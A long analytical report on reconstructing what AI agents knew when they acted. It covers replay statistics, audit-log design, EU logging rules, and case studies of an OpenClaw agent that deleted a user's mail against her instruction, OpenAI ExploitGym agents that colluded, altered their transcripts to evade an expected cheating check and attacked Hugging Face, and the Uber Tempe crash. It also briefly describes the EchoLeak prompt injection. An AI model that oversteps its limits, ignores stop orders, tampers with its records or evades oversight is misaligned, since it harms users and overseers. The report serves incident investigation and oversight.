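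These effects matter most for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across several kinds of chip, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A replay will therefore nearly always delete the folder if the agent was almost certain to delete it. If the agent was about as likely to keep the folder, small numerical differences could change the result, and a long task has many points where this can happen.

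Operators can remove these differences, but doing so can slow the system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found in one scenario that a single request for deterministic output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests that this may be why operators use the method mainly for debugging and verification. Commercial services offer less. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warned developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and gave them a seed, which fixes the random choices, and a system fingerprint, which helps them track changes to OpenAI's systems. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling and does not remove the numerical differences.

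Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make the AI agent OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they held fixed everything they could control. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. An agent's memory files also change between runs, and outside services return different answers. The files that OpenClaw's ordinary code creates, such as settings and folders, were the same every time.

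### From a replay to a rate

A single replay therefore can't show whether the agent was bound to delete the folder. The reviewer can run the rebuilt context many times and count the deletions. If the agent deletes the folder in 35 of 50 runs, the estimated rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 81 per cent. If it never deletes the folder in 50 runs, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent, or the rebuilt context may lack whatever prompted the deletion.

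Knowing how often an agent repeats an action across reruns is more useful for deciding what to fix than a single verdict. If the agent deletes the folder in 2 per cent of runs, the original deletion was unlikely, though a firm with thousands of folders will see such deletions regularly. If it deletes the folder in 95 per cent of runs, the firm should expect it to do the same again. Neither rate establishes what happened inside the model on the original run. To find out whether a particular passage mattered, the reviewer has to compare the rates with and without it, as in the removal tests used for context attribution.

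Rates from repeated runs can also help a reviewer choose between two versions of the context. Suppose the reviewer can't tell whether the harness had cleared the index file from the context, and that the agent deletes the folder in 5 per cent of runs with the file and 90 per cent of runs without it. The deletion was then 18 times as likely if the file had been cleared. A reviewer who had thought the two versions equally probable should now be about 95 per cent confident that the file had been cleared. This assumes the rest of the rebuilt context is correct.

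Replaying one step is fairly simple, since the model only has to write its next command and nobody has to run it. Longer replays need tool results. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguish a live replay, which repeats the original plan on real systems, from a mock replay, which gives the model the recorded results. In a live replay of the lease case, the folder would already be gone. A mock replay avoids that problem, and Vispute and Kadam propose it mainly for testing how a new model or prompt would have handled old cases. But if the model issues a command it didn't issue the first time, the reviewer has no recorded result to give it and has to stop or invent one.

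### Records designed for review

Reviewers would have much less to reconstruct if agents kept better records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures of how complete a log is. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that a reviewer can recover for each recorded action. Suppose five fields are required for each database call: the tool's name, the time, the query, the returned data and any approval. A log that lists all 40 of an agent's calls but gives only the tool's name and the time has 100 per cent coverage and 40 per cent fidelity, and a reviewer can't tell from it what the agent looked up.

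One missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable. Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding whether an agent obeyed a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant log entries has it, then compliance is undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, to check whether an agent obeyed "do not delete anything until I confirm", a reviewer needs a record of confirmations. If the harness never records them, a missing confirmation in the log is no evidence that the user didn't give one.

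Nian and colleagues also want logs to include failed attempts, retries and approvals. In their example, an agent sends an email after reading customer records. The log doesn't show that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, or that a person approved the revised one. Without those entries, a reviewer can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to bypass the check.

They also rank protection against tampering, from ordinary files that anyone can edit to entries with digital signatures. Hash chains fall in between. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, altering an old entry breaks every later link. Protection against tampering matters especially for agents, because an agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit its own transcript. In OpenClaw, a command that appears in the runtime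 logs but not in the transcript may point to tampering, but those logs soon disappear.

Recording actions this carefully doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a system that checks each command before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 commands, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per command, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

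These measures mostly concern what an agent did and whether it was allowed to. A log could do well on them and still leave out what the model had read. Vispute and Kadam's Agent Execution Record comes closer to capturing that. When a search brings passages into the model's context, the record lists the query, the passages' identifiers and their total length. It deliberately omits material that the agent could have searched but that never reached the model. A reviewer could then establish that the model never received the passage about the lease, provided someone had also kept the passages as they stood that day, since an identifier is of little use after the document has changed.

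To determine whether the agent could have obtained a missing fact, a reviewer also needs a list of the agent's tools and permissions and some record of what the store contained.

The Agent Execution Record also requires the agent to state its intention before each action and its conclusion afterwards. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that these statements may be rationalisations, which fits the evidence on models' self-reports. They therefore add three independent recorders, which capture tool calls, shell commands and file changes. The agent can't switch them off or alter their logs. A separate program compares the agent's record with these logs and scores the session on how well they agree. In one deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its command had named Ashburn. A comparison like this would expose the mismatch, but it couldn't show whether the agent's stated reason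 for searching was true.

Solozobov compared six platforms' formats on the action, the model's reasoning and five other properties. The table shows how many of the formats allowed each of those five to be recovered.

| Property | Complete | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy that applied | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Who operated the agent | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What the agent had permission to do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
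| State of the system afterwards | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The result for inputs looks encouraging, but an entry can count as complete for inputs without containing the exact text of a call after clearing and compaction. The examples were also constructed, and one person classified them all with his own software.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, separate what an incident report should contain from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks. The report should give the exact version of the model and system, links to public documentation, settings such as the temperature and random seed, and basic facts about each tool, including its version and what it allowed the agent to do. It can include redacted logs. Developers and the firms that deploy agents should keep much more:

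- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every other component, including filters and the code that assembles prompts;
- timestamps and anonymised identifiers that link these records together;
- a log of changes to the model and the software around it;
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, along with any errors.

Recording each component's inputs would help most in tracing a lost fact. A reviewer who has both what went into the harness and what it passed to the model can compare the two and see that an index entry was removed.

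Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The first failure would call for a better way to mark where text comes from, and the second for a change in how the model responds to text it recognises as malicious. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences.

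*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that logs can be kept both by the company that runs an agent and by the firms whose tools it uses. The company's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider's is better for understanding what the tool did. In the lease case, the shared drive's log could confirm which account deleted the folder and when, even if the agent's transcript were lost.

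### Privacy and storage

A complete record of an agent's inputs copies everything it read, which for an office assistant might include salaries, medical notes and other people's private emails. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigation. They also recommend longer retention where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. They noted that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no retention. A firm with such an arrangement can't rely on the provider for an exact copy, so a reviewer may have only the firm's own records.

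Redaction protects people but can make a replay unreliable. If someone replaces every name in a context with a blank, the model no longer receives the same tokens, and a missing name may have affected its decision. A firm can instead keep the full text under tight access controls and put only the redacted version in the report.

A harness could also save a hash of the exact input at each call. A SHA-256 hash, for example, takes 32 bytes however long the input is. A reviewer who rebuilt the context from other records could compute its hash and compare it with the saved one. A match would confirm every character, which a token count can't do. But the hash can't restore text that nobody kept, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the error is one comma or a whole file.

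Storage costs depend heavily on how the harness saves the text. In the token budget used earlier, the input starts at 15,000 tokens and grows by 4,000 a step. Saving the full input at each of the first 42 steps means storing

42 × 15,000 + 4,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 41) = 4,074,000 tokens

or about 16 MB at four bytes a token. Nearly all of it is repetition. If the harness stores each piece of text once, the total after step 42 is 183,000 tokens, or about 0.7 MB. It would also need a short list for each call of which pieces it included and in what order. The reviewer could then reassemble any input exactly, for less than a twentieth of the space.

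Vispute and Kadam make a similar comparison between their records and a common method that saves the agent's whole state at every step. For a ten-step investigation, they estimate about 560 KB for the saved states and 25 to 130 KB for their own records. They call this preliminary because it rests on a stylised example, not measurements. By either estimate, one session takes up little space. The total becomes significant for a company that runs millions of sessions, which has to protect all that text as well as store it.

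### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system.

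These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far longer than the 24 hours for which OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs. But Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs without specifying which fields they must contain, except for a short list that applies to remote biometric identification. A log of events could plausibly satisfy it without including the text that the model had at each call.

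The Act has separate rules for serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues point out that a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked companies to report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. At the time, the EU hadn't explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

An agent that tidies a property firm's shared drive would probably not count as high-risk in any case. Whether the firm could find out what the agent had read before deleting the lease would depend on the harness the firm chose, the settings it left on and its terms with the model's provider.

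## Three investigations of what a system could take into account

Reviewers of real incidents rarely have a saved decision context, so they have to infer what information the system had from other records. How much they can learn depends heavily on who holds those records. In the three cases below, the holders were a user with an agent on her own computer, a laboratory that invited outsiders in, and a company that had to answer to a federal investigator.

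### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue leads research at Meta on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. For several weeks she let OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, work on a small test mailbox, and it behaved well. In February 2026 she gave it her real one. She had asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began clearing out mail without asking. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident on his weblog.

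In her screenshot of the chat, as Willison describes it, she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and told the agent to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to clear old mail. She stopped it by running to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw and killing the processes.

Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible for a rule typed into the chat, and it would explain why the problem didn't appear during the weeks of testing. If the test mailbox was too small to trigger compaction, the rule would have stayed in the agent's context.

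Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 messages, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident register entry with an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says the agent wiped the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on one press report, records only an attempt to delete emails. The figure of "hundreds" may well come from the agent, which told Yue afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". That figure includes mail the agent only archived, and nobody seems to have checked it against the mailbox.

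No session log appears to be public. *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, published by CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, states that there is no published log, full prompt transcript or post-mortem from the developer. CoClaw isn't wholly reliable. It dates Yue's post to 20 February, although copies elsewhere are dated 23 February, and it reports that she had encouraged the agent to be proactive, whereas she wrote that she had tried to delete such instructions. But its claim that no log was published fits the press coverage, which relies on her posts and screenshots.

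PC Gamer acknowledges that the episode might not be real, partly because Yue never tried the single word "stop". Nothing else points to a hoax, and it would be an odd story for a safety researcher to invent about herself, but no outside party has confirmed the mechanism. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* states as fact that the summary omitted her rule and cites OpenClaw's documentation on compaction. The documentation shows that OpenClaw condenses old conversation into a summary, but not what this summary left out. News reports that repeat Yue's explanation add no evidence beyond her own post.

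### Testing Yue's explanation

The agent's later statement seems to contradict Yue's. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. "Yes, I remember," it replied. "And I violated it." If the rule was in the agent's context all along, compaction can't have removed it.

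But Yue's question restated the rule. Like the Replit agent when it confessed, this agent therefore had the rule in its context when it answered, whether or not the rule was there when it trashed the mail. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that compaction removed the rule, and that the agent would reply like this 90 per cent of the time if the rule had been removed and 95 per cent of the time if it hadn't. The reply should lower the reviewer's estimate only to 69 per cent, so it is almost no evidence of whether the rule was removed.

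The reply includes details that weren't in the question, such as that the agent had archived mail as well as trashing it, so the agent evidently had some record of its actions. That record could have been the recent part of the session, or a file it reopened after Yue had killed the processes. It would have been better to switch off the agent's tools and ask for the exact wording of her first message. Even a perfect quotation would only have shown that the agent had the text when it answered, not that it had the text an hour earlier.

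Compaction is a weaker explanation for why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Those orders were at most a few minutes old, so they are unlikely to have been lost in a summary of earlier conversation. The model may not have received them during the run. PC Gamer reproduces a reply telling Yue that OpenClaw aborts what it is doing when the user sends only the word "stop", and that the user has to repeat it if several tasks are waiting. This suggests that the harness itself acts on that word, and it might hold other messages back until the current task ends. If so, the model hadn't received "Do not do that" when it wrote its next command. If the model had received it, the agent ignored a clear order that it had just read, which makes it more plausible that it also had the original rule and didn't follow it.

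Yue typed the original rule to the agent, so it was supplied, unless a separate run such as a sub-agent issued the deletions. Removal of the rule fits the known facts best. The mailbox was large, and three quarters of the summaries lost the rule in the inbox experiment this case inspired.

But losing a rule against deleting mail doesn't give an agent a reason to delete any, so something else in the context must have. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue gave her instruction while the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts. A summary that kept that job, added the new inbox to it and left out the condition would have amounted to an instruction to do more or less what the agent did. The screenshot fits this reading, since comments in the agent's commands refer to looping until everything old is gone.

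Another user suggested to Yue that she might have had standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet. An instruction that survived in a file could have outweighed her rule without any compaction. It could also have guided the agent after compaction removed the rule, so "removed" and "outweighed" may each explain part of the episode.

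The evidence needed to settle the question was probably on Yue's own machine. OpenClaw's session transcript marks each compaction, so a reviewer could first check the order of events. If the first unapproved deletion came before the first compaction, removal of the approval rule can't explain it. If it came after, the reviewer would need the text of the summary and any recent messages the harness kept alongside it. If the rule was there, the agent either didn't use it or gave something else more weight. If it was missing, Yue was right about the removal, and Chen's test of restoring the rule to the summary would show how much the loss mattered. The reviewer would also want the instruction files as they stood that evening.

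Yue may have read the summary before she posted. If she did, her explanation is much stronger than it looks from outside, but in the quoted posts she never mentions reading it.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done and why. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings appeared on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

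The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after their drafts raised questions about the data. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets, which OpenAI supplied. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

One dataset was a copy of the board where the agents had left messages. It had 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, which the team reassembled into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The other dataset was about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full reasoning from one agent's run.

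OpenAI's choice of transcripts limited what anyone could learn from them. For the first two visits it supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attackers reasoned, but not how many agents knew of the attack and stayed out, because the search tends to miss those agents. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agent had used the message board. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as the data improved. Even the larger set provides no information about agents that never found the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

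To test how complete the records were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, so they estimate that the records cover a bit over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board.

### What the agents knew

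Every agent that had found the board could read its messages, but a message entered an agent's decision context only when that agent read it. To work out what each agent knew, the investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. The order of events was hard to establish because the transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run and none for the actions in between. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

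Misunderstandings could last a long time even though the investigators could read the agents' full reasoning. They first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, which usually referred to the agent handing out much of the work.

The agents were instructed to exploit their target only through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of them had tasks that couldn't be done that way, which the test's designers hadn't intended. These agents worked out how to produce the expected answer without using the flaw, but they didn't submit it, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers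 and received full marks. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents were never told how OpenAI was scoring the test. Knowing this would have removed their main motive for the attack, but telling them would have been a poor fix, because agents who knew that nobody checked for cheating could simply have cheated sooner.

The limits on the task, by contrast, were in the instructions, and the agents discussed them at length. In the reasoning that METR examined, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined the attack because the results might help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. They seem to have noticed the limit and given these other considerations more weight. Their reasoning is stronger evidence than a later confession would be, because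 they wrote it before or while they acted.

It still doesn't prove that the limits had any influence. Proving that would take a removal test, which the investigators couldn't run on the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved because they couldn't query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted it from research access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most or all of the other agents, remained available.

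Many of the agents' transcripts ran to several million tokens, far more than even a million-token context window can hold, so by the time an agent joined the attack it had probably lost the literal text of much of its transcript. Some agents had lost more, because when the computer an agent was working on reset itself, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board. A reviewer who finds a warning early in such a transcript therefore can't assume that the agent still had it two days later, and can more safely rely on reasoning the agent wrote when it made the decision.

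Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. If there had been only one agent, a reviewer couldn't have ruled out that it joined because of an unlucky random choice. The fact that hundreds of agents in similar situations did the same thing is some evidence against that explanation, somewhat like replaying one decision hundreds of times. But the agents' decisions weren't independent, because they read one another's messages and each agent that joined gave the others another reason to join.

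Some of those messages were assignments, and METR notes that agents may have taken them as instructions. One OpenAI researcher said the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The inquiry's scope did not include whether this training explains their behaviour.

### Records that the agents had altered

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so many of them looked for ways to change what the transcripts recorded. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain tool calls where the record differs from what the agent ran. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or larger ones and found none, but they can't rule them out, because a successful alteration might leave no trace. They argue that if agents had made such alterations, some cases of moderate severity would probably have turned up,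 which seems reasonable.

The agents' written reasoning helped here. They made little effort to disguise it, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read it too. In one run, the recorded command should have printed one word, but the transcript shows another. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent remarked that the test had worked. An investigator with only the command log would have had no explanation for the mismatch.

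The message board has a similar weakness. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they consider it unlikely that deletions changed the picture much. But they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, when tampering would have been easiest.

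### A model as the reader

Nobody could have read all this material in the time available. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain at least 780 million words by Google's token-to-word ratio, which would take about 52,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, sorted the messages into categories and picked out passages for people to check. OpenAI provided the model for free, and the team estimates that its usage was worth about $400,000.

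METR acknowledges several problems with this process. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for altered records missed an alteration by the agent that had started the message board. The share of agents found to have been interested in altering their transcripts was at least 20 per cent under a narrow definition and about 50 per cent under a looser one that included some other kinds of interference with the scorer.

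Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of the attackers had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had got approval from the other agents on the board. This kind of error can misrepresent what an agent had taken into account by making a known violation look like an honest misunderstanding.

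Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The team didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but doesn't claim that it would have noticed any lies. The team says that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an inquiry of this size would have been impossible without Sol. Scattered mistakes may not matter much for the large counts and the timeline, but they matter more for the anecdotes about individual agents, which Sol selected and which the investigators often couldn't verify by reading the whole transcript.

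OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, down from over 100 in the private version, so the public version has paraphrases of the rest. It also withheld some context on how the research model had been trained and used. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they mark. They add in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by the substance.

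### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in November 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

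The vehicle, which had no language model, used software to detect objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), assign each object to a class such as vehicle or bicycle, and predict where it would go. To predict a path, software needs at least two positions, from which it can calculate speed and direction. Uber's software kept a history of each object's positions, but whenever it changed the object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. The table gives the Board's timeline.

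| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
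| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car starts to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car had been travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or nearly 20 metres a second, so it was some 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. It hit her at about 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

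The car had recorded the object's history, but in the terms used for language models, that history was removed. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes, so the full series of positions would have shown an object crossing the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified the object the same way for only 0.3 seconds, in which a walker moves about 40 centimetres. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it had 0.1 seconds of history.

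The lost history is only part of the explanation. The software assumed that vehicles and bicycles would normally follow their lane, and at both those moments it had a little history and predicted that they would. Even with a longer history, that assumption might still have influenced the prediction. The software's design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian.

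By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had the information it needed to brake, but it didn't because Uber had built in a one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if this could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert. This resembles a case in which other considerations outweighed a fact, except that here engineers had set the priority in advance and an investigator could find it in the design.

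### How the Board divided the causes

The Board had the car's recorded sensor data and the classifications and predictions the software computed from it. It also had interviews, the operator's phone and streaming records, and video of the road and the operator. The video showed her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it, and the records showed a television programme streaming on her phone.

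Uber later ran a revised version of its software on the recorded sensor data. The new version identified the pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the sensors had supplied enough information, although Uber ran the test itself. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the discarded history, because Uber had also changed several other things.

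The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures to counter complacency in people supervising automation, all because of its inadequate safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of such tests.

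The software doesn't appear in that list as a separate cause. The Board described its failures in detail, but treated them as limitations that Uber should have anticipated and managed. There is a good case for this, since experimental software will make mistakes, and Uber put a person at the wheel for that reason. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, rarely reviewed the video of its operators, and disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Most of the repairs that the findings point to were Uber's to make, though someone who read only the first sentence of the probable cause might conclude that the answer was a more careful employee.

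### Access and independence

| | Yue's inbox | OpenAI's agents | Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The user, then journalists | Two people from METR and one from Redwood | A federal agency |
| Time taken | Posts within the day or soon after | Four weeks, six days of them on site | 20 months |
| Main records | Posts and a screenshot; the rest stayed on her machine | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI selected | Vehicle data, video, phone records, interviews |
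| Power to demand more | Yue's own, over her own machine | None; OpenAI agreed to requests | Subpoena |
| Control of publication | Yue | OpenAI could redact | The Board, within laws on trade secrets |

Yue had the fullest access to her own case, but she was not independent, because she had set up the agent, lost the mail and admitted to a "rookie mistake". The journalists were independent but had no access. If she published the summary and the transcript up to the first deletion, with the private mail blacked out, other people could check her explanation in an afternoon.

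The investigators at OpenAI took no fee and drew their own conclusions, but the company chose the dates in scope, agreed on the seven questions with them, and supplied both the data and the model used to analyze it. They could not examine OpenAI's handling of the incident. These limits matter less for the question of what the agents knew, because the transcripts are detailed, than for the question of whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

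The Safety Board depended on Uber too. It lets companies join an investigation as parties, which supply data and specialists who understand the technology but have no role in the Board's analysis or its decision on the cause. The biggest difference from the other two reviews is that Uber couldn't have ended the investigation by declining to cooperate. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that OpenAI didn't have to make so much detail public, and OpenAI let the outside researchers in voluntarily. Another laboratory with a similar incident could keep the transcripts to itself.

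## How reviewers judge a decision made with less information

Yue, the investigators at OpenAI and the Safety Board all knew how their incidents had ended before they began investigating the causes. Most reviewers do, because a deletion that harms nobody rarely leads to a review. So even a reviewer with a perfect copy of the decision context also knows the result, which the system didn't. Psychologists have measured two errors that follow from knowing the result. Hindsight bias is overestimating how foreseeable the result was, and outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

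### How foreseeable a result seems afterwards

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, five groups of students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

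Students who had read nothing about the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. False reports had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent from those who had read nothing about the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 points.

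The outcome students read about also changed which facts seemed important to them. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read that the British won, and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. A reviewer who knows about the lease may likewise find its line in the index obvious, although the agent had that line among as many as 180,000 other tokens.

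Fischhoff then told new students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it, and the small improvement over the first experiment could easily be chance. In the third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. This experiment most resembles a review of an AI system, because the reviewer also has to reconstruct how a situation looked to someone else.

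*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's database of replications, lists one successful replication of the second experiment and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has a very similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so it may well use the same data. Seda and colleagues point out that the outcomes in these passages are emotionally neutral, unlike the loss of a company's database.

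### Judging a decision by its result

A reviewer might estimate the risk correctly and still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated this effect in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind this and similar decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

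Someone judging a medical case could suspect that the physician knew more than the description said, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. The ratings run from −30 to 30.

| His choice | What happened | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
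| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |
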